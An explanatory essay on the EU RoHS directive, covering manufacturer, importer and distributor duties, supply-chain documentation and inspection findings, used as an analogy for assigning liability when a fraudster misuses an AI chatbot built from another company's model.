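# The RoHS rule on who answers for a product, and whether it should decide who is liable for misuse of AI models

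## RoHS, the AI supply chain and the question of who answers for misuse

RoHS, short for Restriction of Hazardous Substances, is the European Union law that limits lead, cadmium and eight other substances in electrical and electronic equipment sold in the EU. It covers nearly everything with a plug or a battery compartment, including kettles, laptops and phone chargers. The company that puts the finished equipment on the EU market under its own name must ensure that it complies, and importers and shops have further duties. The firms that make the solder, plastic and chips inside have no such duty.

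Many AI products also contain a bought-in part, a model that another company trained, and it is usually the most important part. That makes RoHS a tempting pattern for deciding who should answer when somebody uses an AI product to do harm. Applying it to AI first requires defining "liable", which can refer to several obligations, and "AI developer", which can refer to several companies.

### What RoHS is for

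The law is mainly about waste. The European Commission's page on the directive describes discarded electrical equipment as one of the fastest-growing waste streams in the EU. The lead solder in a radio does its owner little harm, but it becomes a hazard when someone shreds, burns or buries the radio. The EU passed its first restriction in 2003. The stated purpose of the present version, the European Union's *Directive 2011/65/EU* (2011), is to protect health and the environment, including the sound recovery and disposal of waste equipment. When the Commission considers adding a substance to the restricted list, the directive requires it to examine whether the substance hinders recycling, could escape into the environment or could expose waste workers to unacceptable doses, and whether a less harmful substitute exists. A companion law covers collecting and recycling the equipment itself.

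The ten substances are lead, mercury, cadmium, hexavalent chromium (used in metal plating), two groups of brominated flame retardants and four phthalates, which soften plastics. The limit is 0.1% by weight of each homogeneous material, or 0.01% for cadmium. A homogeneous material is one that cannot be separated further by unscrewing, cutting or grinding. A charger therefore breaks the rule if its cable sheath contains too much lead, even if that lead is a tiny fraction of the charger's total weight. The Commission grants exemptions where, for example, substitution is impracticable or the substitutes are unreliable.

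RoHS is one of a large family of EU product laws. The European Commission's official handbook to them, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), covers about thirty, including laws on toys, lifts, medical devices, fireworks and drones. Most of them use CE marking, the letters "CE" found on products such as phone chargers. Under RoHS, the manufacturer uses the marking to declare that the product meets the rules, and no public authority has to approve it before it goes on sale.

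The laws in this family also apply at the same point, when a company places a product on the market. This means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether for money or free. The product must meet the requirements in force at that moment. A factory in Poland may make leaded chargers for export outside Europe without breaking RoHS, because it never places them on the EU market. A phone company that gives chargers away to new subscribers must comply, just as a seller must.

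This common design dates from 2008, when a decision supplied standard provisions for use in each separate product law, according to *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament. The design is now under review. A Commission evaluation in 2022 found that it concentrates on first sale, although a product that someone repairs or recycles may need checking again later. That limitation matters more for software, which its maker can alter every week, than for a charger. Imports are also a concern, and in September 2026 the Commission was preparing a law that would introduce liability for online marketplaces, a fee to pay for market surveillance, and centralised enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026).

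### One charger, three kinds of responsibility

Suppose a brand sells a phone charger whose cable sheath contains lead well above the limit. The brand bought the cable from a specialist cable maker, which had used a lead compound to stabilise the plastic.

A national authority buys the charger in a shop, sends it to a laboratory and finds the lead. The brand has breached its **compliance duty**, which it owes to the state. It may have to withdraw the charger from shops and recall it from buyers, and it may face a fine or prosecution. The authority can act on the laboratory result alone, without showing that the lead hurt anyone.

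Now suppose a toddler chews the cable and falls ill, and the parents sue. Their claim concerns **civil liability**, the obligation to compensate a person who has suffered harm. The European Commission's guide covers this in a short separate section because it comes from different legislation, a 1985 directive on defective products that a 2024 directive replaces. Under the 1985 rules, the parents need not prove that the brand was careless, but they must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, which is much more than the authority had to establish. Either kind of responsibility can also arise without the other, because a charger containing lead may never injure anyone and a lead-free one may still electrocute its owner.

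The brand, meanwhile, turns to its contract with the cable maker, which promised to keep lead below the limit and to cover the brand's losses if it failed. Lawyers call such a **contractual promise** an indemnity. It lets the brand recover money from the cable maker afterwards, but it gives the brand no defence against the authority or the parents, and it is worth nothing if the cable maker has gone bankrupt. EU sales law has a similar rule, which the Blue Guide mentions in a note. A shop that has to repair or replace faulty goods for a consumer can in turn hold the producer liable in their business relationship.

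RoHS creates only the compliance duty. The European Union's directive requires governments to set penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but none of its 28 articles gives an injured person a right to compensation or obliges a supplier to reimburse its customer. The parents and the brand both have to rely on other law.

There is a practical case for this arrangement. Much of the harm that RoHS is meant to prevent occurs years after the sale, in recycling yards and landfills where lead from thousands of products has mixed together. A worker with lead poisoning would have little chance of proving whose charger caused it, so the threat of lawsuits would put little pressure on any one brand. Authorities can check products against a limit before anyone falls ill, without having to trace the lead back. How useful RoHS is as a guide to AI misuse depends largely on whether that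 misuse is more like this sort of harm or the case of the toddler and the cable.

People who write about product law sometimes confuse these obligations. Ashton notes that EU law does not make online marketplaces liable for products that traders offer on them, and that a reform of customs law will let a marketplace choose to take on an importer's obligations, including those on product compliance. The briefing calls this an optional "liability". But an importer owes its obligations under a law like RoHS to the authorities, and an injured buyer could not use them to claim damages. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, because a proposal to make AI companies "liable for misuse" might mean fines for releasing an unsafe model, damages for the victims, or both.

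### Four companies and a fraudster

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many different products. Suppose Company A trains one, a large language model, and supplies it to business customers. Company B fine-tunes A's model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. B uses transcripts of customer-service calls to make the model answer as an experienced agent would. Company C builds B's version into a chatbot, adds instructions, filters and a chat window, and sells it under its own name. Company D, a telephone company, puts C's chatbot on its website to answer questions about bills.

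A visitor to D's website gets the chatbot to write several hundred messages in D's house style, each warning readers that their line will be disconnected unless they confirm a card number. The visitor sends the messages, and a retired teacher loses her savings.

This is misuse, in which a customer or a third party uses a product to cause harm that its supplier did not intend. The fraudster is most to blame, and the criminal law deals with fraud. But fraudsters are hard to find and often have no money left by the time the police find them. Product law of the RoHS type does not bind them either, since end-users have no responsibilities under it, according to the European Commission's guide. That leaves the four companies, each of which had some chance to prevent the fraud.

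| Company | Role | What it might have done | Nearest counterpart in the charger trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Upstream model provider | Trained the model to refuse to write fraudulent messages | The cable maker |
| B | Fine-tuner | Checked that its own training had left those refusals intact | A workshop that treats the cable before assembly |
| C | System provider | Confined the chatbot to questions about telephone service | The brand on the charger |
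| D | Deployer | Noticed that one visitor was asking for hundreds of messages | An office that buys chargers for its staff |

B's role in the chain is the one least familiar from the charger trade. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that a company that modifies a model can raise the risk by making the model more capable or by weakening the original company's safety features. B may do either unintentionally, for example by trying to make a helpful telephone agent and ending up with a model that refuses less often. B may also fail to notice the risks it has added, because companies that modify a model can lack the access or information needed to find them. A, by contrast, knows its model well but is unlikely to foresee what every customer will do with it.

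Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, trace part of this difficulty to the technology. A model built for one job, such as scoring loan applications, usually has to be rebuilt from scratch before it can do another, but a general-purpose model does not. B can fine-tune it without knowing how A built it, and A need not know that B has done so, or why. The same model might go into a tool for drafting contracts, a program that invents bedtime stories and a system for sorting job applicants, each with its own dangers. Wang and colleagues conclude that spreading the work over many companies in this way makes it harder to assign responsibility.

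Real chains are often shorter. C may take A's model as it stands, with no B in between, and one company may fill several places. OpenAI, for example, supplies models to other businesses and also sells its own chatbot, ChatGPT, to the public, which makes it both A and C.

### Which company is the "AI developer"?

In the example, the question is whether an AI developer should answer for the fraud on D's website in the way that RoHS makes the charger brand answer for the lead in its cable. In ordinary usage, "AI developer" could refer to more than one of these companies. Williams and colleagues call A an "upstream developer" and B a "downstream developer". They define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another company's model by fine-tuning or scaffolding it. Scaffolding means surrounding the model with software that extends what it can do. They exclude companies that use a model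 as it is for a specific purpose, so they would count C as a developer only if it had modified the model in one of these ways. C's own engineers, who spent a year writing the chatbot, would probably call themselves AI developers in either case.

On one reading, the developer is C. The comparison with RoHS is then fairly direct, because C, like the charger brand, assembles a product partly from other people's components and markets it under its own name. The Blue Guide makes the manufacturer of a finished product responsible for the compliance of the whole, and warns that a product made from CE-marked parts does not necessarily comply. If the same rule applied to AI, C would answer for the entire chatbot, including whatever A and B had put into the model. The rule would affect A and B only through C, which could demand test results and indemnities from them or buy elsewhere.

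On the other reading, the developer is A, the company people usually have in mind when they argue about the dangers of powerful models. If A's model is a component, A is in the same position as the cable maker, which owes the authorities nothing under RoHS. By analogy, A would owe them nothing for its model, so the RoHS rule would count against holding A responsible.

But A may be more than a component maker. A power supply that a factory builds into a television is part of the television, while a similar power supply sold on its own is a finished product, and whoever markets it has to comply with RoHS. Under the European Commission's guide, components and sub-assemblies may count as finished products, depending on the wording of the particular law, and must then comply when a company first supplies them. A model can likewise be a component or a finished product, since A may license it to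 B and C, offer it to the public for direct use, or do both. The EU's AI Act, in the definition that Wang and colleagues quote, already refers to a general-purpose model both as something that a company places on the market and as something that others can integrate into their own systems. If the model itself is the product, the trigger that puts the duty on the charger brand would put it on A.

Researchers disagree about which end of the chain regulators should concentrate on. Wang and colleagues would aim rules at particular uses of AI and their effects, which suggests regulating C and D. They argue that rules for models in general can rely on little except technical properties such as size and computing power, which are often poor proxies for harm. Williams and colleagues expect that duties on A will be necessary, including duties to limit what can go wrong when others modify its model.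 They regard upstream companies as a sensible place to start because those companies are generally well resourced and can take effective measures. Both papers are chiefly about regulation, and deciding which company the state should supervise does not determine whether A should pay the retired teacher.

The comparison with RoHS therefore has to be tested twice, once with C as the developer and once with A as the developer. In each case, the duty owed to the state is a separate question from the teacher's claim for her savings.

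## How RoHS puts the duty on the company that markets the equipment

RoHS binds companies according to their role in bringing finished equipment to a buyer. The European Union's directive lists four such "economic operators": the manufacturer, the manufacturer's authorised representative, the importer and the distributor. A company that makes only components is none of these, so the directive does not bind it. Nearly every duty in the directive is written as an instruction to governments, which "shall ensure" that companies do certain things. The rules that companies must follow are therefore in national law, and the penalties differ from country to country.

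### The definitions

Article 3 defines electrical and electronic equipment as equipment that needs electric current or an electromagnetic field to work properly, or that generates, transfers or measures current. The upper limit is 1,000 volts for alternating current and 1,500 for direct current. One intended function that needs electricity is enough, so a gas cooker with an electric clock falls under the rule. The exclusions in Article 2 include weapons, most vehicles, equipment designed to go into space and, since a 2017 amendment, pipe organs.

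The manufacturer is the company that makes the equipment, or has it designed or made, and "markets it under his name or trademark". On the usual reading, the name requirement applies in both cases, so a brand with no factory is a manufacturer, but a contract factory that assembles chargers for other companies' brands is not. An importer is a company established in the EU that places equipment from outside the EU on the EU market. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who supplies the equipment commercially, such as a wholesaler or a shop.

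A manufacturer or importer can place each individual product on the market only once, as the European Commission's *What does it mean 'placing a product on the Union market'?* explains. This applies to each item separately, even when items are the same model. For example, the limits on four phthalates began to apply to medical devices on 22 July 2021. A dealer could still sell a blood-pressure monitor with too much phthalate in its cable after that date if the manufacturer had first supplied it on 21 July, but an identical monitor first supplied a week later was illegal.

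First supply requires a finished product and an offer or agreement to transfer it, but not delivery. A charger in the manufacturer's own stock is not yet on the market, and neither is one that a customer has ordered but the factory has not made.

Equipment that a company builds for its own use also generally does not count as placed on the market. However, the law firm Cooley (2022) noted that an example in the 2022 Blue Guide suggests that products do count when a manufacturer supplies them to its own employees. This uncertainty matters little for chargers, but it would matter more for a company that trained an AI model and kept it for its staff.

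### The limit, and a charger that fails it

Article 4 contains the prohibition, which also covers cables and the spare parts used to repair or upgrade equipment. The limits apply to each homogeneous material.

Take a charger that weighs 50 g and contains 0.1 g of solder, of which 37% is lead.

- Lead in the charger: 0.1 g × 0.37 = 0.037 g
- Lead as a share of the whole charger: 0.037 ÷ 50 = 0.074%
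- Lead as a share of the solder: 37%

Lead makes up less than 0.1% of the whole charger, but the charger fails because the limit applies to each homogeneous material, including the solder. The solder could contain at most 0.1 mg of lead, and it contains 37 mg, which is 370 times the limit.

If the limit applied to the whole charger, a manufacturer could pass the test by fitting a heavier case. The lead in the same solder would be 0.12% of the weight of a 30 g charger, which would fail. The heavier charger would pass, though both would contain the same 37 mg of lead when they reached the recycling yard. Measuring each material separately prevents this. It also means that a breach always lies in one particular material, which the brand has often bought from somebody else.

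The exemptions are just as specific. Annex III allows lead in solders with a high melting temperature, which it defines as alloys containing at least 85% lead. A solder with 85% lead may therefore be legal where a solder with 37% is not. In the consolidated text of July 2026, the general form of this exemption expires on 30 June 2027, and several versions for specific uses expire at the end of that year. A manufacturer that relies on the exemption has to know which solder is in its product, what the solder is used for and when the exemption for that use expires.

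### What the manufacturer signs for

Under Article 7, before the first sale, the manufacturer must ensure that the equipment is designed and produced within the limits, and must compile technical documentation showing this. It then assesses the product through a standard procedure called "internal production control", or pays someone else to carry out the procedure. If the product passes, the manufacturer draws up an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the finished equipment. The equipment must also carry a type, batch or serial number and the manufacturer's name and address, so that authorities can contact the manufacturer about a suspect product.

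The manufacturer must keep the declaration and the documentation on file for ten years after the equipment goes on the market. It also needs procedures to keep later batches within the limits, and must take account of any design change. If its cable supplier switches to a cheaper plastic in March, a test report from February may no longer apply. It must keep a register of faulty equipment and recalls, and keep its distributors informed. If it has reason to believe that chargers it has sold break the limits, it must immediately correct the fault, withdraw the chargers or recall them, as appropriate, and inform the authorities in every member state where it supplied them.

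Under Article 13(3), by drawing up the declaration, "the manufacturer shall assume responsibility for the compliance of the EEE" (electrical and electronic equipment). This responsibility covers the equipment as a whole, with no exception for bought-in parts or for a manufacturer whose supplier lied. A brand would gain nothing by failing to draw up the declaration, because it must still supply only conforming equipment, and the missing declaration would be a further breach.

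The manufacturer can give some of the work to an authorised representative, a company in the EU that keeps the documents and deals with the authorities on the manufacturer's behalf. Under Article 8, however, the representative's mandate cannot include ensuring that the design conforms or drawing up the technical documentation.

These rules rely heavily on the manufacturer's own word. Under Article 16, governments must presume that equipment with the CE marking complies unless there is evidence to the contrary. To balance this, Article 15 requires governments to penalise improper use of the marking and allows criminal sanctions for serious cases.

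### Importers and shops

An importer has less paperwork than a manufacturer, but its duty to place only complying equipment on the market is as strict as anything in Article 7. It must first make sure that the manufacturer has carried out the assessment, compiled the documentation, and added the CE marking, serial number and address. The importer adds its own name and address and keeps a copy of the declaration for ten years. If it has reason to believe that a charger breaks the limits, it must hold the charger back and tell the manufacturer and the authorities. None of these checks would reveal lead in a solder joint if the manufacturer's file were wrong or falsified, so an importer that wants to be certain has to pay for a laboratory test.

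A distributor, by contrast, must "act with due care" under Article 10. In particular, it must check for the CE marking, for documents in a language that local users can easily understand, and for the names and addresses of the manufacturer and importer. A shop that has made these checks and has no reason for suspicion has met the article's express requirements, even if the charger later turns out to contain lead. If it suspects a breach, it must stop selling the product, inform the authorities and make sure that any breach is corrected.

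Due care can include more than the checks Article 10 names, because the article introduces them with the words "in particular". The Dutch environment and transport inspectorate, ILT, tells distributors to make two checks that the article does not name: that the manufacturer has a procedure for ensuring compliance, and that it keeps a register of non-compliant products.

The directive also makes the supply chain traceable. Under Article 12, each economic operator must be able to tell the authorities, for ten years, who supplied it with the equipment and which other operators it supplied. An inspector can use this to follow a charger from a shop back to the importer and the brand. But the duty covers equipment, not parts, so the trail it guarantees ends at the brand. To learn who made the solder, the inspector has to look in the brand's technical file or ask the brand.

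### Changing the name or the product

Article 11 treats an importer or distributor as the manufacturer in two cases. One is when it places equipment on the market under its own name or trademark. A supermarket that orders foreign chargers with its own logo on them becomes responsible for the technical file and the declaration of conformity, and must keep both for ten years, even if its staff have no experience making electronics. This is because buyers and inspectors see only the supermarket's name, and the supermarket chose the supplier.

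The other way is to modify equipment already on the market in such a way that its compliance "may be affected". Suppose a dealer buys used chargers, resolders their loose connections and sells them again. Because the rule says "may", the dealer has the manufacturer's duties if the repair could have taken a charger over the lead limit, even if a laboratory later finds no lead. The dealer's solder would not put the original brand in breach, since the charger complied when the brand first supplied it. A householder who mends a charger for personal use has no such duties, because Article 11 applies only to importers and distributors.

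Software changes can have a similar effect under EU product law more broadly. According to the law firm White & Case's summary, *Revised EU “Blue Guide” on product rules zooms in on e-commerce*, the 2022 Blue Guide clarifies when a software change modifies a product so substantially that it needs a new assessment. This seldom matters under RoHS, because new software doesn't change how much lead is in a charger. It would usually matter for AI, where the product is mostly software.

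### Parts inside a product and parts on their own

The Commission explained in its 2012 RoHS FAQ that parts used in finished equipment must meet the substance limits, since the equipment cannot comply if its parts do not, but they need no CE marking of their own. Parts sold on their own need neither comply nor carry the marking. ZVEI's *RoHS Component or Electrical Equipment*, a guideline from the German electrical industry association, likewise derives the duty on parts from the limits on homogeneous materials, and reserves the CE marking and the declaration for finished products.

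These answers can be reconciled even for a reel of solder that its maker sells on its own and that later goes into a charger. When the maker sells the reel, nobody has placed any equipment on the market, so the limits do not yet apply. They apply once a charger containing the solder reaches the market, and the companies that supply the charger answer for it. The solder maker may not know that its product went into a charger. Another customer could have used the same reel in a car or a satellite, both of which are outside RoHS.

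There are limits to this freedom. Article 4 expressly covers spare parts, so a replacement circuit board for a washing machine has to meet the limits although it is not a finished appliance. (Parts for equipment that was on the market before the restrictions began are exempt, which spares people from scrapping an old machine for want of a board.)

Some parts, such as a television power supply sold separately, are also products. ZVEI points out that the directive's definition doesn't specify when an object counts as "equipment"; the guideline's test is whether an end user can use the item directly. The same USB cable can be a component when its maker sells it in bulk to a charger brand and a product when a shop sells it on its own to consumers. ILT lists USB cables among the cheap devices in which it finds relatively many breaches.

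### What each company owes for the leaded solder

Suppose a Malaysian company made the solder in the 50 g charger, and a contract factory in Vietnam assembled the charger for a Taiwanese brand. An importer in Gothenburg brought it into the EU, and a shop in Malmö sold it.

| Company | Role under RoHS | Position once a laboratory finds the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Solder maker | None | No breach of RoHS, though it may have broken its contract with the factory |
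| Contract factory | None, because it does not market the charger under its own name | No breach of RoHS, though it may have broken its contract with the brand |
| Brand | Manufacturer | Responsible for the breach, whether or not it knew about the lead |
| Importer | Importer | In breach as well, because it may place only complying equipment on the market |
| Shop | Distributor | Must stop selling the charger; in breach only if it was careless or carries on selling |

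A company's role depends on what it did in the transaction, not on its usual business. If the shop had ordered the charger straight from Taiwan, it would have been the importer. If it had also put its own logo on the box, it would have been the manufacturer. If the brand had been a Danish company that shipped the chargers to Denmark and sold them itself, there would have been no separate importer, and the brand alone would have answered for the first supply.

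Some companies limit their duties by buying only from suppliers inside the EU. The Swedish Chemicals Agency (Kemikalieinspektionen) met such companies during its inspections. In its report on checks of home electronics, *Tillsyn av hemelektronik 2025* (2026), the agency explains that they are distributors and face lighter requirements than manufacturers or importers. It warns that they can still end up with illegal products if a European supplier has made no clear demands of its own suppliers.

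### First supply or every supply

According to the same Swedish report, the agency must report certain suspected breaches to the police or prosecutors, including excessive levels of a restricted substance. The relevant offence in Sweden's Environmental Code depends on placing the product on the market, which under RoHS means supplying it in the EU "for the first time". For the leaded charger, the agency would therefore report the importer in Gothenburg but not the shop in Malmö. A prosecutor then decides whether to investigate. A conviction requires intent or negligence, although the brand or importer has a duty to comply regardless of what it knew.

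The agency can still forbid the shop to sell the charger, and can impose a charge of 10,000 kronor if the shop cannot show who supplied the charger. Only the manufacturer pays the 20,000-kronor charge for a missing CE marking.

Suppose the plastic in the charger's cable also contains short-chain chlorinated paraffins, which manufacturers use to soften plastic and make it less flammable. The agency regularly finds these paraffins in cables. They are covered by a different EU law, on persistent organic pollutants, under which a company places a product on the market every time it supplies one. Kemikalieinspektionen would therefore report the shop for the paraffins but not for the lead, although both were in the same charger and the shop may have known nothing about either.

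REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, works in the same way as the law on pollutants. Its definition of placing on the market covers any supply to a third party, whether paid or free. Some restrictions in REACH nevertheless refer to placing on the market "for the first time". The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) explains that these words limit the restriction to the first person who supplies the substance, mixture or object in the EU, whether a manufacturer or an importer. Legislators can evidently choose either rule, since REACH uses both.

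A first-supply rule puts the burden on companies that can influence the design or refuse the shipment, and it spares small shops from answering for substances they can't test. A rule that counts every supply gives authorities more companies to pursue, which is useful when the first supplier has disappeared or never had an office in the EU. It also gives each seller a reason to ask questions before buying.

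However, the definition alone does not determine who can be penalised. The shop escapes prosecution in Sweden because the criminal offence there is placing equipment on the market, but other countries can penalise other acts. In the Netherlands, ILT warns distributors as well as manufacturers and importers that they may be fined if a device breaks the rules.

The words "for the first time" relieve companies further down the chain, such as the shop. The solder maker escapes because RoHS regulates equipment, and solder is not equipment. Changing RoHS to count every supply would make the shop responsible too, without affecting the solder maker. For AI, whether a model counts as a product is likewise a separate question from whether only its first supplier should answer for it.

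REACH can apply to companies up and down the supply chain, because its restrictions may cover substances and mixtures as well as objects. It also requires suppliers to tell their business customers when a product contains more than 0.1% by weight of any of about 250 substances that the EU regards as especially hazardous. RoHS puts no such duty on the makers of parts, so a charger brand that wants to know what is in its solder has to ask its suppliers.

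## How the duty reaches component makers, and how often it fails

The Malaysian solder maker in the last example could not break RoHS, whatever it put in its solder. It still has a reason to leave out the lead, because a brand that sells chargers in the EU cannot use leaded solder and will buy from another supplier if it has to. RoHS relies on this commercial pressure to influence every company that supplies the brand. How well the pressure works depends on what the brand asks its suppliers and how carefully it checks their answers.

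### The file behind the declaration

No brand can test everything it buys. *Management of Chemical Risks in the Supply Chain* (Cliquot, 2007), a master's thesis that draws on interviews with six electronics companies, quotes an industry expert who said a mobile phone has 50 to 350 components, each containing two to 20 materials. At the upper end, a brand would have to check 7,000 materials in one phone.

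Manufacturers therefore work mainly from documents. They usually follow the procedure in *Technical documentation for the assessment of electrical and electronic products* (2016), published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes technical standards for electrical goods worldwide. The standard's European version, EN IEC 63000:2018, is "harmonised", meaning that European standards bodies adopted it at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. Companies need not follow it, but those that do gain a legal presumption in their favour.

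The manufacturer starts with the product's materials, parts and sub-assemblies, including anything the factory adds during production, such as solder, paint or glue. It judges how likely each one is to contain a restricted substance and how far it can trust the supplier. Technical knowledge narrows the search. For example, phthalates are organic compounds, so they are unlikely to be in a metal bracket. To judge the supplier, the manufacturer considers its record on earlier orders and any audit results.

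The manufacturer uses these judgements to decide what evidence to collect. It may accept a supplier's declaration, or a signed contract, confirming that the part is within the limits. It may ask for a material declaration, which gives the amounts of particular substances in the part. Or it may rely on laboratory results. The standard allows any combination and leaves the manufacturer to match the evidence to the risk.

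| Part | Substances to look for | What the brand knows about the supplier | Evidence it might collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plated screw | Hexavalent chromium in the plating | Ten years of trouble-free orders | Signed declaration |
| Solder | Lead | Passed an audit last year | Material declaration for the alloy |
| Plastic case | Brominated flame retardants | One bad delivery three years ago | Contract with a maximum content, plus occasional tests |
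| Cable sheath | Lead, cadmium, phthalates | New supplier | Material declaration and a laboratory test |

The brand must then decide whether each document is good enough to go into the file. The IEC suggests considering where the document came from, who signed it, what that person is responsible for, and its date. A declaration has to cover a specific part or material, or a specific range of them, so a general assurance that a supplier is "RoHS compliant" is not enough. The finished file contains a description of the product, the documents, a key that matches them to the parts, and a list of the technical standards used. The manufacturer must keep the file valid.

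This procedure does not require a laboratory test, so a brand that misjudges a supplier can follow every step and still sell a charger with lead in it.

### Presumptions and promises

Article 16(2) of the directive requires governments to presume that materials, components and equipment comply if they have been tested or assessed under harmonised standards listed in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption covers components even though their makers have no duties under RoHS. A cable maker can have its cable tested once and send the results to twenty charger brands for their own files. But the presumption only concerns proof, so the brand is still responsible for any excess lead that an inspector's laboratory finds.

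The documents also matter between the companies. Besides the promised limit, a contract can contain an indemnity that covers the cost of withdrawn stock and replacement cables. In principle, the brand can then claim from the contract factory, the factory from the cable maker, and the cable maker from the company that sold it the plastic. However, each claim needs its own contract, and the loss stays with the first company whose supplier cannot pay or never made the promise.

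As the first RoHS restrictions approached, one of the first things brands demanded was certificates of conformity. Cliquot explains this as an attempt to limit their legal liability. In a country such as Sweden, where a conviction requires intent or negligence, these certificates might help a brand show that it had taken care, but the brand still had a duty to comply.

They did, however, spread the restrictions to companies that RoHS does not mention. The chip maker Intel received 1,200 requests for information about materials in the first half of 2004, two years before the ban took effect. Tyco Electronics, an American component maker, searched its range for hexavalent chromium, found it in products such as die-cast parts and fasteners, and tested alternatives. Industry representatives told Cliquot that trivalent chromium, a less toxic form of the metal, had replaced it in many components.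 Parts that had been iridescent yellow or bronze were now blue.

The message did not always reach companies clearly. About two weeks before the ban began, a consultant at a conference Cliquot attended presented a survey of Taiwanese electronics companies. Most had heard of RoHS, but more than half had misjudged how much work it would take to comply. Tyco complained that many customers had invented their own definitions of compliance and their own reporting requirements, so a supplier might have to answer the same question in many ways.

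### Sony's cadmium cables

Even before RoHS existed, a bad component could hold up a brand's products. In late 2001 the Dutch authorities blocked 1.3 million Sony PlayStation consoles and 800,000 accessory packs because their cables contained too much cadmium, a metal that can damage the kidneys if it builds up in the body. The goods were worth more than €180 million, or about $160 million, according to The Register's *Dutch officials seize cadmium-packed PlayStation kit*. The case fell under earlier restrictions, which limited cadmium to 0.01%. The trade site Game Developer reported that, according to the Dutch authorities, each cable contained three to 20 times the limit, which would be 0.03% to 0.2%.

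Sony questioned the regulators' interpretation of the rule, the environmental news site Grist reported. It also said that the cables posed no health risk to users and that the cadmium would cause harm only if people disposed of the cables incorrectly. But incorrect disposal is common. Even in 2020, EU countries collected electrical waste equal to only about 46% of the average annual weight of equipment sold in the preceding three years, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 2011/65/EU* (2023).

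Sony replaced the cables anyway and hoped to resume limited shipments by mid-December. It refused to recall consoles already sold in Europe, and The Register reported that Sony would keep shipping the cadmium cables to countries with less strict laws.

Neither The Register nor Game Developer named the company that made the cables, and Sony apparently had trouble tracing the cadmium. Cliquot quotes a 2006 book by Daniel Esty and Andrew Winston, who describe an 18-month search that included inspections of more than 6,000 factories and led to a new system for managing suppliers. They put the total cost at over $130 million, although Sony had declined to give a figure at the time. Their account may be a little dramatised, since it sets the crisis in the week before Christmas and Game Developer dated the blockade to November.

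If their estimate is roughly right, the faulty cables cost Sony about four-fifths of the value of the impounded goods. The Dutch authorities imposed this cost without identifying the cable maker or having any power over it. They held the consoles, and Sony had to find out where the cadmium came from.

Sony was unusually easy to pressure, however. It had three things that many sellers of cheap chargers lack: a famous name to protect, a warehouse full of consoles just before Christmas, and enough business to get its inspectors into thousands of factories.

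### What inspectors find

For its 2025 inspection, Sweden's Kemikalieinspektionen bought mostly low-priced electronics from 92 companies. Its staff examined most of the products with an X-ray fluorescence (XRF) instrument, which identifies the chemical elements at the surface of a material, and sent selected parts to a laboratory. Of the 209 products, 63 (30%) exceeded a limit in RoHS, REACH or the law on persistent organic pollutants. In 59 of those, lead was over the limit, sometimes in cable plastic but also in solder on circuit boards, loudspeakers and small motors.

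Of the products that broke the RoHS limits, 83% carried the CE marking. In each case, the manufacturer had declared compliance for a product that its own checks should have stopped. This figure is not enough to work out how often CE-marked products fail in general, because that also depends on how many compliant products carry the marking. But it does suggest that inspectors looking at cheap electronics should not rely much on the marking.

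Failures were even more common in REF-10, a 2022 project in which inspectors from 26 countries checked products against several chemical laws at once. The European Chemicals Agency's *Integrated chemical compliance of products* (2023) reports that 170 of 329 electrical products (52%) failed, and that 164 of them broke RoHS. The failure rate was 58% for chargers and 30% for cables. Products from inside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) were no more likely to comply with RoHS than imports, with failure rates of 52% and 47% respectively.

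Neither project measured the failure rate for the whole market, because inspectors look for products that are likely to fail. Kemikalieinspektionen intends to keep checking cheap electronics because it knows it will find many faults there. In REF-10, each national authority chose which products and substances to test. The European Chemicals Agency thinks the rate for lead was probably high because inspectors were efficient at picking out suspicious solder joints.

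Targeting can make the failure rate that inspectors find much higher than the rate for the whole market. Suppose a market contains 1,000 products, of which 100 are cheap gadgets, and 40 of the gadgets and nine of the other products break the limits. Inspectors who test only the gadgets will find a failure rate of 40%, but the rate for the whole market is 4.9%.

A 2017 impact assessment for the EU estimated that 23% to 28% of electrical products did not comply with RoHS. The European Commission repeats this estimate in its evaluation but warns that differences in how countries inspect and report rule out strong conclusions about compliance. In a joint project on USB cables and contacts in 2016, authorities found excessive levels of restricted substances in 38 of 157 products (24%), and a 2019 project on products with LED lamps or batteries found 25%. Comparing these figures with the one from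 REF-10 can't show that compliance is getting worse, because each project tested different goods.

Inspectors in the 2016 project also examined the technical documentation for 18 products and found that eight sets did not meet the requirements. That is a small sample of suspect goods, but it suggests that some brands do not carry out the supplier checks properly, which is a separate problem from suppliers lying to them.

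The consequences are also not always severe. REF-10 inspectors found 434 failing products, including non-electrical ones, and authorities most often responded with written advice. They imposed fines in 76 cases and no sanction in 231, although some cases were still open when the project ended. Losing the right to sell the goods may matter more to a company. Authorities banned sales in 168 cases, and companies withdrew products voluntarily in 169. Only 29 cases led to a recall from the public.

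### Has the amount of lead fallen?

The European Commission concludes that the total amount of these substances has fallen sharply, which can be true even if many suspect products fail. A study for the Commission's evaluation estimated that the amount of lead, cadmium and mercury in electrical equipment fell by around two-thirds between 2003, when the EU adopted the first restrictions, and 2016.

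This number comes from a model built on the assumption that companies complied, which is much of what one would want to find out. The researchers set the concentration of restricted substances in components without an exemption at zero. They also left out the exempted uses, although a later study put the lead in the most important of these at over 10,000 tonnes. Other laws and changes in demand were pushing in the same direction, so RoHS cannot account for all of the reduction. For cadmium, a separate database pointed to an increase in recent years.

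Estimates of the lead in discarded equipment are somewhat more persuasive. They fell from about 70,000 tonnes in 2011 to 28,000 tonnes in 2020, even though people were throwing away more products. These estimates also rely partly on assumptions about what typical products contain, but they are consistent with component makers' redesign of their parts. A plausible explanation for all this evidence is that the large brands and their suppliers mostly changed their materials while many sellers of cheap goods did not, but the evaluation does not establish this.

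Companies found it hard to separate the cost of RoHS from that of other product laws. The 11 businesses that reported using fewer than three full-time posts for RoHS work averaged 0.28 of a post a year. Redesigning products cost more, mostly in the early years, when companies had to find and test substitutes. The Commission judged that the benefits of RoHS are probably greater than its costs, but could not put a monetary value on the total of either.

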